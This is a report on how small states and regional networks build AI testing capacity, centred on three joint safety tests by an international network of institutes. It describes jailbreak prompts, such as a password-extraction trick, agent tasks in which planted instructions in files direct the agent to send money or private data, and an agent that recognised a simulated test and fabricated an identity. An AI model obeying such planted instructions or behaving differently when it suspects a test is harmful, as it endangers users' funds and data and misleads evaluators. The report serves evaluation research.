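The project came closest to testing at a one-day meeting in Paris in May 2025. The agenda, UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), gave two hours to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and other ways of testing. One speaker came from NoLeFa, a pilot for the EU's planned testing facilities. Another session covered how supervisory authorities of different sizes should organise themselves and work with their peers. These are the right subjects for a small regulator, but the participants only discussed testing and did not run any tests.

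The fullest account of what the project delivered is an update to *UNESCO announces new AI project* (2023), a blog post by BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. The update mentions training materials, national workshops and sessions for regulators across the EU in late 2025. The post is a weak source because it dates the announcement of UNESCO's network of supervisory authorities to December 2025, six months after UNESCO launched the network in Bangkok.

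That network is open to the public bodies that oversee AI in their own countries. UNESCO launched it in June 2025 alongside a similar network for universities and civil society, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has since joined, and SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Network of AI Supervisory Authorities* lists international expertise and the exchange of best practices as the benefits. In March 2026, UNESCO held an information session for officials in Libreville, Gabon, as part of a drive to recruit more members in Africa and elsewhere, according to SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), an item in a Shanghai university's newsletter.

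A network like this could spread testing skills fairly cheaply if its members shared their prompts and scoring rules. Accounts of its activities so far describe meetings and exchanges of practice. For now, it gives an official in Libreville a useful contact abroad, but that contact may never have tested a model either.

### Southeast Asia's network

Malaysia announced early in 2025 that it would lead the creation of an AI safety network for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025), a commentary from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, lists the network's aims as safety research, responsible adoption and common standards. ASEAN leaders adopted the founding text, the Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October (ASEAN, 2025).

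According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the declaration left digital ministers to work out how the network would operate and find a sustainable way to pay for it, and Malaysia was to bring them a formal proposal. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) lists the network's intended functions as promoting best practice, capacity building, research, and partnerships with industry and outside governments. The list does not include testing models, although a research programme could include it.

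In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that the ASEAN network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). The network still did not formally exist on 18 July, when ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao, said in Shanghai that it would be "formally established within this year" (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026). He called it the first network of its kind endorsed by a region, but gave no budget, staff numbers or programme of work.

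The ASEAN leaders met again in Manila in November. The Daily Tribune's *Marcos cites DEFA, power grid as chairship milestones* (2026) reports that the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., named an agreement on digital trade and progress on a shared electricity grid as the main results of his country's year as chair. The report does not mention the safety network. That omission is weak evidence about the network's progress, because the list was a politician's account of his successes and the year had six weeks left. Still, thirteen months after the declaration, the network had a name and a home city but had not published a test.

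Singapore takes the chair for 2027. It is the obvious member to help the others because it already has a safety institute that tests models. But a chair has only a year and many other priorities. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports plans to help the region's businesses through shared AI tools and easier movement of data between countries. Singapore could do more for the network by lending it two engineers, which it can do without being chair, than by putting it on a summit agenda.

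Malaysia now plans to build a testing capability too. *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*, a 2026 article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, describes a new Malaysian AI Safety Institute that will carry out safety assessments, testing and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The government hopes the institute will make the country a regional hub. If it succeeds, the engineers in Kuala Lumpur will work for Malaysia, not for the network's secretariat in the same city. Laos or Cambodia would then depend on Malaysia's willingness to share, much as they would on Singapore's.

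Japan may be the quickest source of outside help. In Hanoi in January, the digital ministers adopted the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026). The Japanese text, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, includes a commitment to cooperate with the ASEAN network on AI safety. *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (Daily Tribune, 2026) reports that in November the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, highlighted the launch of a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership. Japan has its own safety institute, so the partnership could grow into twinning if the two sides agree on a skill to pass on and a date for doing so, though the newspaper report gives neither.

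### A proposed institute for Africa

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposed an AI safety institute for Africa, which had none at the time. The paper found concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the African states for which it had data. Many countries have computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks, so an institute could recruit some of its staff from within government. Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek co-wrote both this paper and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the source of the four operating conditions for evaluators, so the two papers' agreement about Africa's needs is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups of researchers would be.

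The institute is one part of a five-part plan. The others are a policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable people first, public education about AI, a yearly forum on AI safety under the African Union, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. The language tests would suit an institute, because somebody has to write them, run them on each new model and keep them up to date.

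The researchers argue for a continental body partly on political grounds. African countries share a history of outside powers overriding their sovereignty, and they now depend on American and Chinese companies for models and data centres. Each country has little influence alone, but the African Union can represent them together. The paper also describes risks that testers elsewhere could easily miss. AI-altered audio clips aggravated ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, as did deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. A useful African test might check whether a model refuses to write ethnic incitement in Amharic or Tigrinya as reliably as it does in English.

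However, a continental institute would answer to governments, and some of the dangers Segun and colleagues describe come from governments. Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear that the authorities will use facial recognition against their opponents. Ugandan police credit their cameras with helping to arrest more than 836 suspects. If member states controlled what the institute tested, they could steer it towards foreign chatbots and away from their own cameras. The institute would need written authority to design its own tests before its first politically awkward case.

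### What neighbours can supply to one another

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published an article in July 2026 arguing that stronger regional capacity may prove more valuable than isolated national institutes. Cost is one reason to believe this. If the African Union's 55 members split a budget like the American safety centre's $10 million equally, each would pay roughly $180,000 a year. The eleven members of ASEAN would pay about $900,000 each. Either sum is far below the cost of a national institute, and members would not each have to build the same test.

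Small countries lack experts as well as money. If each country had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of employing an elicitation expert, and the chances were independent, a group of eleven would have a 43% chance of including at least one, and a group of 55 would have a 94% chance. On these assumptions, pooling looks very effective, especially for Africa.

But the chances are correlated, because low public salaries, scarce computing power and better jobs abroad drive experts out of neighbouring countries too. If every member lacks elicitation expertise for the same reasons, pooling their staff will not supply it. If only one member has an expert, she has to serve the whole region, which may leave her own government's work undone.

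*ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (Vietnam Investment Review, 2026) reports that ASEAN Foundation research, supported by Google's charitable arm, found uneven digital maturity and institutional capacity among member states, and persistent gaps in digital skills and cybersecurity across the region. Unevenness helps a network because strong members can teach weak ones, but gaps that all members share do not help. Singapore can fill some of ASEAN's gaps. Africa had no equivalent in 2025, although Kenya has taken part in the international network's joint tests.

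Shared language is a stronger reason to pool evaluation expertise in Africa than in Southeast Asia. Kiswahili, Hausa, Arabic, French and Portuguese are each used in several African countries, so one well-made test can serve many regulators. In Southeast Asia, Malay and its close relative Indonesian are used in several countries, but Thai, Khmer, Burmese, Lao and Vietnamese are each spoken mainly in one, and a Thai speaker, for example, cannot check a Khmer test.

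Shared risks are a firmer basis in both regions. Online fraud, for instance, is a common concern for ASEAN's members, and police and victims there know what a convincing scam message looks like in their own languages. They could write test tasks that an institute in London would find hard to invent. But a model's ability to break into a company network hardly depends on where it is tested, so a regional body that built its own version of AISI's cyber range would spend most of its budget reproducing published results.

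A sensible regional body would therefore start with tests that depend on local knowledge and borrow the rest. From the beginning, it would need at least one partner skilled in elicitation, either a strong member such as Singapore or an outsider such as Japan. Without that skill, it may write fluent, locally relevant prompts that never get past a model's first refusal.

### Many institutions or one new body

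Regional networks do not solve the problem that a few companies control the most capable models. In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led more than 30 mostly European countries in a call for stronger controls on frontier AI. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) summarises their demands as mandatory tests before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. The countries also want access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which small regulators are looking for too.

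The call also suggests exploring a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring governments together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. The countries that signed have not yet created anything the call proposes.

Komaitis supports the demands for testing but doubts the need for a new institution. His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, the United States set up a team to coordinate responses to such incidents. Countries, companies and universities formed their own teams, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST let them exchange information. The US team did not become a world authority. Komaitis wants AI testing to develop in the same way, with expertise close to where people use the technology and common standards that make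 a result from Nairobi comparable with one from London. He accepts that not every country needs a laboratory for frontier models.

Smaller countries benefit from this arrangement because they keep control over what they test, they learn by doing the tests, and no single institution's mistake misleads everyone. They can also begin now. The Atlantic Council makes a similar case for a federation of institutes, and adds that political agreement on global bodies will be slow but technical cooperation can start without it.

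The comparison with the internet fails on access, however. A university's response team could inspect the university's own computers after an attack, but a safety institute in Nairobi cannot inspect a model on a developer's servers in California without the developer's permission. Komaitis notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and that institutes will need controlled access to models, but connecting institutes that lack access does not give them any. His approach works best for models whose weights anyone can download. Access to closed models depends on bargaining power, and a company can ignore one small state much more easily than an institution that speaks for dozens.

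That is the best reason to create a new body, and it supports one with a fairly narrow role. The body could negotiate access, vet the evaluators who receive it and check that they keep secrets, while national and regional institutes design and run the tests. Even the internet has some central coordination of this kind through ICANN, which Komaitis cites. ICANN coordinates names and addresses without running the networks that use them. If a larger body wrote the tests itself, its smaller members would get results but develop little skill of their own.

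Governments may not agree even on the narrow version. Without the cooperation of the countries where the leading developers are based, it would have no more power over those developers than AISI has. According to Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report from an Egyptian news site, Japan declined to sign the final document of an international meeting on AI security hosted by France in November 2026, saying it was too early to commit to a particular approach. At the same meeting, Takaichi promised closer cooperation with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information. A regulator in Cambodia is therefore likely to get help from a Japanese tester some years before it can apply to a new international institution.

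## Three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes

Japan and Singapore, the most likely sources of help for a regulator in Cambodia, have already tested AI models with other governments. Both belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, which ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The members learned a good deal about how translation, scoring and test settings can distort a result, but much less about frontier models, because anyone could download most of the models they tested.

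### Ten members and a change of name

The American institute founded the network in November 2024, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute. The other members come from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In late 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", and the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind evaluation. The joint tests already had that focus, since each was mainly a study of evaluation methods.

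In December 2025 the American institute hosted the members in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. They agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose before building it, check transcripts for faults, give uncertainty estimates and consider how safeguards work in different languages. The UK institute became the network's coordinator for 2026 and promised more detailed guidance, which the network published in July.

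| Exercise | Subject | Models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot on test settings | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Up to February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages, with a parallel cybersecurity strand | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language strand |
| July 2025 | Agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking | Two unnamed models in each strand |

### The pilot

The institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the pilot. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published, on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Evaluators have to choose how to word the instructions, how long an answer may be and how much randomness to allow, and the pilot showed that these choices can change the score. Two institutes can therefore get different scores for the same model on the same questions.

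The pilot included results for Kiswahili and Yoruba, but Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in analysing them. In the next exercise, people who could read each language reviewed the answers.

### Safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language strand of the second exercise. The members wanted a common way to test safeguards in different languages and to know how far they could trust an automated judge to score the answers.

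The institutes tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some of these languages have plenty of text for training models, while others, such as Telugu and Farsi, have little.

The full set contained 699 prompts. Four hundred came from a benchmark by MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI tests, and dealt with violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property. Another 48, on private and sensitive information, came from a Japanese dataset. The other 251 were jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its instructions. One told the model to keep a password secret, asked four trivia questions and then asked for the password. The members produced over 6,000 translations of these prompts, by hand or by correcting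 machine translations.

Singapore's institute, which led the strand, ran both models in all ten languages. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human reviewers answered the same two questions, and their answers were used wherever they disagreed with the model judge.

The reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not reveal which model received which score. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. This is fairly reassuring for ordinary requests, but the safeguards were much weaker against jailbreaks. Japan's institute found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

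The Korean results point the same way. Reviewers counted 127 cases in which a jailbreak worked in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. A split this uneven would be extremely unlikely if language made no difference. In French, the average gap from English was only about one point, but both models did 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks. A regulator who saw only the average would have concluded that the safeguards worked equally well in French.

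The languages were not tested equally, though. Canada's team used 148 prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi, and left out the jailbreaks in both, so the scores for those two languages don't cover the hardest part of the test.

### What the language reviewers caught

The reviewers' notes include several reasons not to rely on machines to translate the prompts and score the answers, although doing so would have cost far less.

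Small errors in translation changed what the test measured. In one English prompt, the user asked the model to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which gave the model less reason to refuse. Machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin, and a native speaker had to rewrite much of it.

The models also often replied in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and a further 42% entirely in Mandarin. In Japan's part of the exercise, some models often answered Japanese prompts in English, and 62% of the outputs on the MLCommons prompts were in English. In such cases, a high safety score is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it does use the local language.

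Refusals also differ between languages. An English refusal usually starts with "I cannot". Farsi speakers may find that rude, and in Farsi the models tended to explain first and decline later, or to offer a lawful alternative. The judge missed most refusals that did not come at the start of the answer, although a Farsi speaker could recognise them easily.

Some judgements required local knowledge. When a user asked for secret information about a defence ministry, the model refused in one Farsi answer to disclose any, but suggested passing such information on through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram. The judge rated the answer acceptable. Another prompt was a request for help copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so copying it there was not an offence and the model did not need to refuse.

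An answer could also pass because the model did not understand the question. When one model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father, it produced incoherent text and then a biography of the actress Reese Witherspoon. Reviewers marked many such irrelevant answers as harmless, but a better model might understand the same question and give a dangerous answer.

Human reviewers were also an imperfect standard. Telugu and Farsi each had only one reviewer. Korea used four, who often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they reread an answer. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so inconsistent reviewers are unlikely to explain the main findings.

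### From chatbots to agents

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, which are models that can act through tools, such as software for sending email or transferring money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands of this testing, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

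The fraud and leakage strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The members also had to translate about 130 software tools into each language, which was harder than translating prompts. For example, if a person's name appeared in both a task and a tool, they had to change it in both, or the tool would not find the person. The tools only simulated their effects, so no agent could move real money.

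In some tasks, a malicious user might ask the agent to find a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent requests that a careless agent could handle badly. In one, the user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

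Model A, a larger closed-weight model, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed about 23%. Both did far worse than the chatbots tested in the second exercise. Seah and colleagues take this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, though they acknowledge that the models and tasks had also changed.

The pass rates are also difficult to interpret because incompetence lowered an agent's score on innocent tasks but could raise it on planted instructions. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but it failed an innocent one if it refused or could not use the tools. An agent that could not carry out a planted instruction did no harm, so it could pass.

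Canada's reviewers found signs of this in Farsi. On the leakage tasks, Model B scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English, which makes it look safer. But far more of its tool calls failed in Farsi, and the reviewers suspected that it was worse at following the planted instructions. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. France's team recommended reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of task, which would at least show where the points were earned.

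Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English and attributed much of the problem to unrealistic tools. One agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then advised the user to treat such simulations responsibly. Its behavior in the test doesn't show whether it would have refused a real request.

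These results also came from one run per model and language. With only 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, so most of the small gaps between languages could be due to chance.

### How far to trust an automated judge

A small institute cannot pay people to read thousands of answers in every language, so it has a strong reason to use an automated judge. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu cases. The disagreement rate was 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay.

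The third exercise used two judges. One disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had caused few problems in the chatbot exercise, so a judge that does well on one kind of test may not be reliable on another. However, the two exercises may have used different models as judges.

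Part of the increase in disagreement may come from a change in procedure. Japan's team reported that reviewers in the second exercise could see the judge's verdict, which may have influenced them. In the third, the organisers kept the verdicts off the main scoring sheet. The earlier disagreement rates may therefore be too low.

Judges often accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though harmful advice followed. They could also be too literal. In the French version of the password test, a model said that it could not reveal the password, but added that the password was not "Delta012". The password was "Delta012", yet the judge concluded that the model had kept the secret.

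Such errors can inflate the measured rate of harmful answers. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are harmful and that the judge errs 15% of the time in both directions. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 85 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 harmless ones. The measured rate is therefore 22%, more than double the true rate. If the judge errs 41% of the time, the measured rate is about 43%.

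In general, if *h* is the true share of harmful answers and *e* is the error rate, the judge reports *e* + *h*(1 − 2*e*). The first term inflates the score of a safe model. The second shrinks the difference between models, as a comparison with another invented model shows:

| Judge's error rate | Reported harm, model with 10% harmful answers | Reported harm, model with 20% harmful answers | Reported gap |
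|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 15% | 22% | 29% | 7 points |
| 41% | 42.8% | 44.6% | 1.8 points |

Small gaps take large samples to detect. With a perfect judge, an evaluator would need about 200 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a judge that errs 41% of the time, the evaluator would need about 12,000 from each.

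An evaluator who knew the error rate could reverse the formula to recover the true figure, but only if the judge erred equally often in both directions, and real judges did not. Japanese reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 answers to the MLCommons prompts unacceptable. The judge flagged 41 of these, missed the other 40 and flagged no acceptable answers. It would have reported a harm rate of about 10% when the true rate was about 20%, whereas the judge in the invented example overstated the rate.

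Japan's team saw promise in this judge as a screening tool because it never flagged an acceptable answer. That assessment seems generous, because evaluators use screening to decide which answers people can skip, and they would have skipped half of the harmful ones.

An automated judge can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others within the same test. In Japan's analysis of the English agent tasks, a judge passed 28% of one agent's leakage tasks with planted instructions, while human reviewers passed 84%. On innocent tasks, the same judge passed 72% of the other agent's attempts, while the reviewers passed 28%. Each figure is based on only about 25 tasks, but the gaps are large. Making the judge stricter or more lenient overall would improve one result and worsen the other, so an institute that uses an automated judge needs people to check a sample of its verdicts in each language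 and on each kind of task.

### Settings and broken tasks in the hacking tests

The hacking strand, like the pilot, examined how much the settings matter. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, called E and F, on 119 capture-the-flag tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. In the standard version, each model attempted every task ten times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The evaluators then changed one setting at a time.

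The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. In one set of runs, Model E solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks but only a tenth of the harder Cybench tasks. Changing the instructions made no significant difference. Removing a tool had only a small effect on success, because the agents usually found another way to run the same commands. They used many more tokens to do so.

The two models responded differently to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At higher temperatures Model E tried a wider range of approaches but solved fewer tasks. Its Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. Model F's score hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited the randomness. The closing summary by Seah and colleagues swaps the two models, so a small team that copied settings from it would set up both models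 wrongly.

Raising the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and returns began to diminish before one million. Model E reached the limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. Model F often stopped long before the limit. These limits would be far too low for some newer models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving at 100 million tokens. Seah and colleagues recommend finding the right limit for a comparable model before each full test.

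Model F had mixed results on 57% of the Intercode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a team with little money could stop at five. By that standard, one run was too few for the fraud and leakage strand.

The evaluators also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that worked in an ordinary browser but failed in the test environment. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved these tasks by other means, so the faults do not account for every failure, but they may have made both models look weaker than they were.

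A small institute can catch this kind of fault without a specialist in frontier models by having someone read the transcripts of failed attempts and check whether success was possible. In San Diego, the network's members included transcript checks among their agreed practices.

### What the tests could not show about frontier models

None of the exercises aimed to rank models or decide whether one was safe to release. Vij and colleagues call their safety results indicative, and Seah and colleagues put method ahead of the models' abilities. The choice of models with public weights suits this purpose because institutes in several countries can run the same version without asking the developer, and the developer cannot withdraw it halfway through. However, the results may not apply to the strongest closed models, as Seah and colleagues acknowledge about the hacking strand.

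The results are also less useful because the two agents are anonymous. A Kenyan regulator who wanted to know which agent handled Kiswahili safely could learn that Model A passed about half its tasks and Model B a fifth, but not which products those were. Concealing the names kept attention on the method and probably made publication easier, but it also meant that regulators could not use the results in a case.

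The pass rates for hacking are also of little use for describing current models, and the token limit is out of date. At the pace the UK institute estimated in February 2026, the cyber capabilities of AI models would have grown about tenfold between the July 2025 exercise and November 2026. The advice on translation, human review and broken tasks depends much less on which model is tested, so it should last longer.

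Several models looked safe in Farsi or Telugu partly because they understood too little to be dangerous. A frontier model that handles those languages well would lose that protection, and the joint tests cannot show whether its safeguards would make up for the loss.

### The United States and the period since July 2025

The United States did not take part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues count it among the participants in the second, but it is not listed for that exercise's language strand, so it may have contributed only to the cybersecurity strand.

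The American institute's absence in July 2025 does not prove that it withdrew from joint testing altogether. It hosted the San Diego meeting five months later, and a NIST statement in February 2026 still listed the United States as a member. In that statement, NIST said the institute would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science, but did not mention joint tests. The hacking strand of the third exercise still used the US institute's version of Cybench and its agents.

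Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after the July 2025 exercise. The network's members have since produced a list of agreed practices and written guidance, both of which can help a small institute design its own test. But their latest published joint measurements are of agents that are at least sixteen months old.

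## Kenya's part in the joint tests and who controlled them

Kenya is the only African member of the international network, and its role grew between the second and third joint tests. In the second test, Kenyan staff judged models' answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote test tasks. Neither test's report mentions them running a model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, Adan and colleagues use this record to ask whether taking part in an evaluation gives an institute the ability to carry one out.

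### A framework for control

Adan and colleagues set three conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their equipment. They must be able to run and repeat the tests. Their institution must last long enough to keep testing as models change. A body can meet one condition and fail the others. For example, a university team may be free to publish whatever it likes but run out of computing credits next month.

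The framework's name, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers design authority and infrastructure authority. The researchers split design authority into framework authority, which means controlling the rules, and content authority, which means supplying tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules. For example, Kenya has content authority if it writes a task about a fraudulent text message, while Singapore has framework authority if it decides whether an agent can pass by first asking the user a question.

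An evaluator has infrastructure authority if no provider can withdraw resources at will during the funded period. A charity's grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own resource, while free credits from a cloud company count only partly. The distinction is reasonable, though a team can no longer rely on either kind of support once the grant ends or the credits expire.

Access means the terms on which an evaluator can use these resources, including for how long and whether it runs models itself or works on outputs others produced. An adequate evaluation is technically rigorous and suited to the place it is meant to inform. Independence is the freedom to choose which models to test, publish the findings, keep testing new versions and attack a model hard without risking future access. The researchers record credit separately, so co-authorship does not count towards an institute's independence.

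The two kinds of authority combine into four configurations:

| Configuration | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or both sides | Others | Kenya in the joint tests |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | AfroBench, a test set for 64 African languages that ran on Google and OpenAI credits |
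| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that tests speech recognition |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office in the third joint test |

The first three come from twelve African projects, which the researchers selected from more than 200 sources. Some of these projects needed little hardware. Sunbird's study of Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu took about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors, which an American foundation paid for. A Barcelona team studied fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in those countries supplied the scans, but the team designed the study and analyzed the data in Spain. A lack of hardware is unlikely to explain that division of work. Neither project tested a frontier model, which can cost much more, as AISI's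 cyber tests show.

### The record of all ten members

Adan and colleagues coded what every member of the network did in each joint test, because projects from a single continent cannot show whether weak control comes from poverty or from how institutions organise shared tests. This gave them 29 records, ten each for the first two tests and nine for the third, which the United States skipped. Three researchers did the coding from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

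The figure of 29 slightly overstates the evidence. The report on the pilot names only the three members that led it, so the other seven members' records for that exercise are blank. The remaining 22 records document a role, with three each for Singapore and the United Kingdom and two for each of the other members.

| Members | Exercises they led | Exercises in which they ran models | Exercises they led or designed new parts for |
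|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | Three | Three | Three |
| Japan, United States | One | One | One |
| Australia | None | Two | Two |
| France | None | One | Two |
| South Korea | None | One | One |
| EU AI Office | None | One | None |
| Kenya | None | None | One |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three exercises. Australia ran models in two but led neither. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running models in any of them.

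Adan and colleagues conclude that the leaders of each exercise also ran the models, but this depends on who counts as a leader. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a third leader of the July 2025 exercise. Japan has no recorded run in that exercise, so if the page is right, one institute led without running any models. But Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the United Kingdom as leaders of the strands, and the Australian page lists the United Kingdom twice, so Adan and colleagues' coding is probably more accurate.

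### From judging answers to writing tasks

Kenya started from very little. It took the last of the network's ten places, though Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement. Shortly before the first meeting, *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that Kenya had not yet said clearly whether it would create an institute.

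In the second exercise, Singapore ran the Kiswahili test on two models and sent Kenya their answers, a scoring guide and a tool for calculating the results. Kenyan reviewers judged the answers, explained where they disagreed with the automated judge, and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. They found differences of up to 31 percentage points between the models. Members had discussed the categories of harm, but Singapore built the tools that applied them, and Kenya did not choose the models.

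Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the July 2025 exercise, about one in eight, and the simulated tools that went with them. The tasks covered impersonation and phishing, in which a fraudster tricks people into giving away passwords or money. Kenya and France were the only members to contribute new tasks without leading a strand. Kenya also translated the test into Kiswahili, reviewed the results and helped analyse records of the hacking runs.

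Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on Moonshot, its own testing platform. It also supplied the scoring guides and led the analysis. The same four Kenyans are listed as contributors to both reports, so the team kept the experience it had gained. But with a team this small, one or two resignations could undo much of the progress.

One Kiswahili result shows why it matters who can run a model. Kenyan reviewers passed Model A on all 13 fraud tasks that contained a planted instruction. Japan's reviewers passed each agent on at most four of the 13 in either English or Japanese. Model A may have resisted the instructions in Kiswahili or failed to understand them, or the Kenyan reviewers may have applied the rules differently. A second reviewer could check the scoring from the existing records, but someone would have to reword the instructions and run Model A again to tell whether it resisted or misunderstood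 them.

France and South Korea could follow up questions of this kind. French staff noticed that the automated judge had to infer the type of task it was scoring, which the organisers already knew. They wrote a simpler prompt, added a question about failed tool calls, and tried it on a model they ran themselves. Korean staff tested Model A at eleven randomness settings, five times each, and found no significant difference in its behaviour.

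According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated compute. Its staff can now write tasks, translate them, judge answers and analyse records of test runs. The joint tests gave them no documented practice in setting up a model, choosing its settings or doing new runs to investigate surprising results.

For the language test, Kenya could fill part of this gap without anyone's permission. Vij and colleagues put the datasets and scoring measures on Moonshot for public use, and anyone can download the two models. This qualifies the finding by Adan and colleagues that Kenya has no documented right to repeat the test. Kenya would also need a machine it lacks, but a fairly modest one would do. Gemma 2 has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one data-centre graphics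 card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The agent test would be harder to repeat, because Model A's weights are closed and its name is not public.

### National income and the division of work

Poverty may not be the reason that Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, never ran a model. Canadian staff did much the same work as the Kenyans, even though Canada is rich and CSIS reports that its government had pledged C$50 million for an institute. The Canadians translated and judged answers in Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for those languages, and helped with the hacking records.

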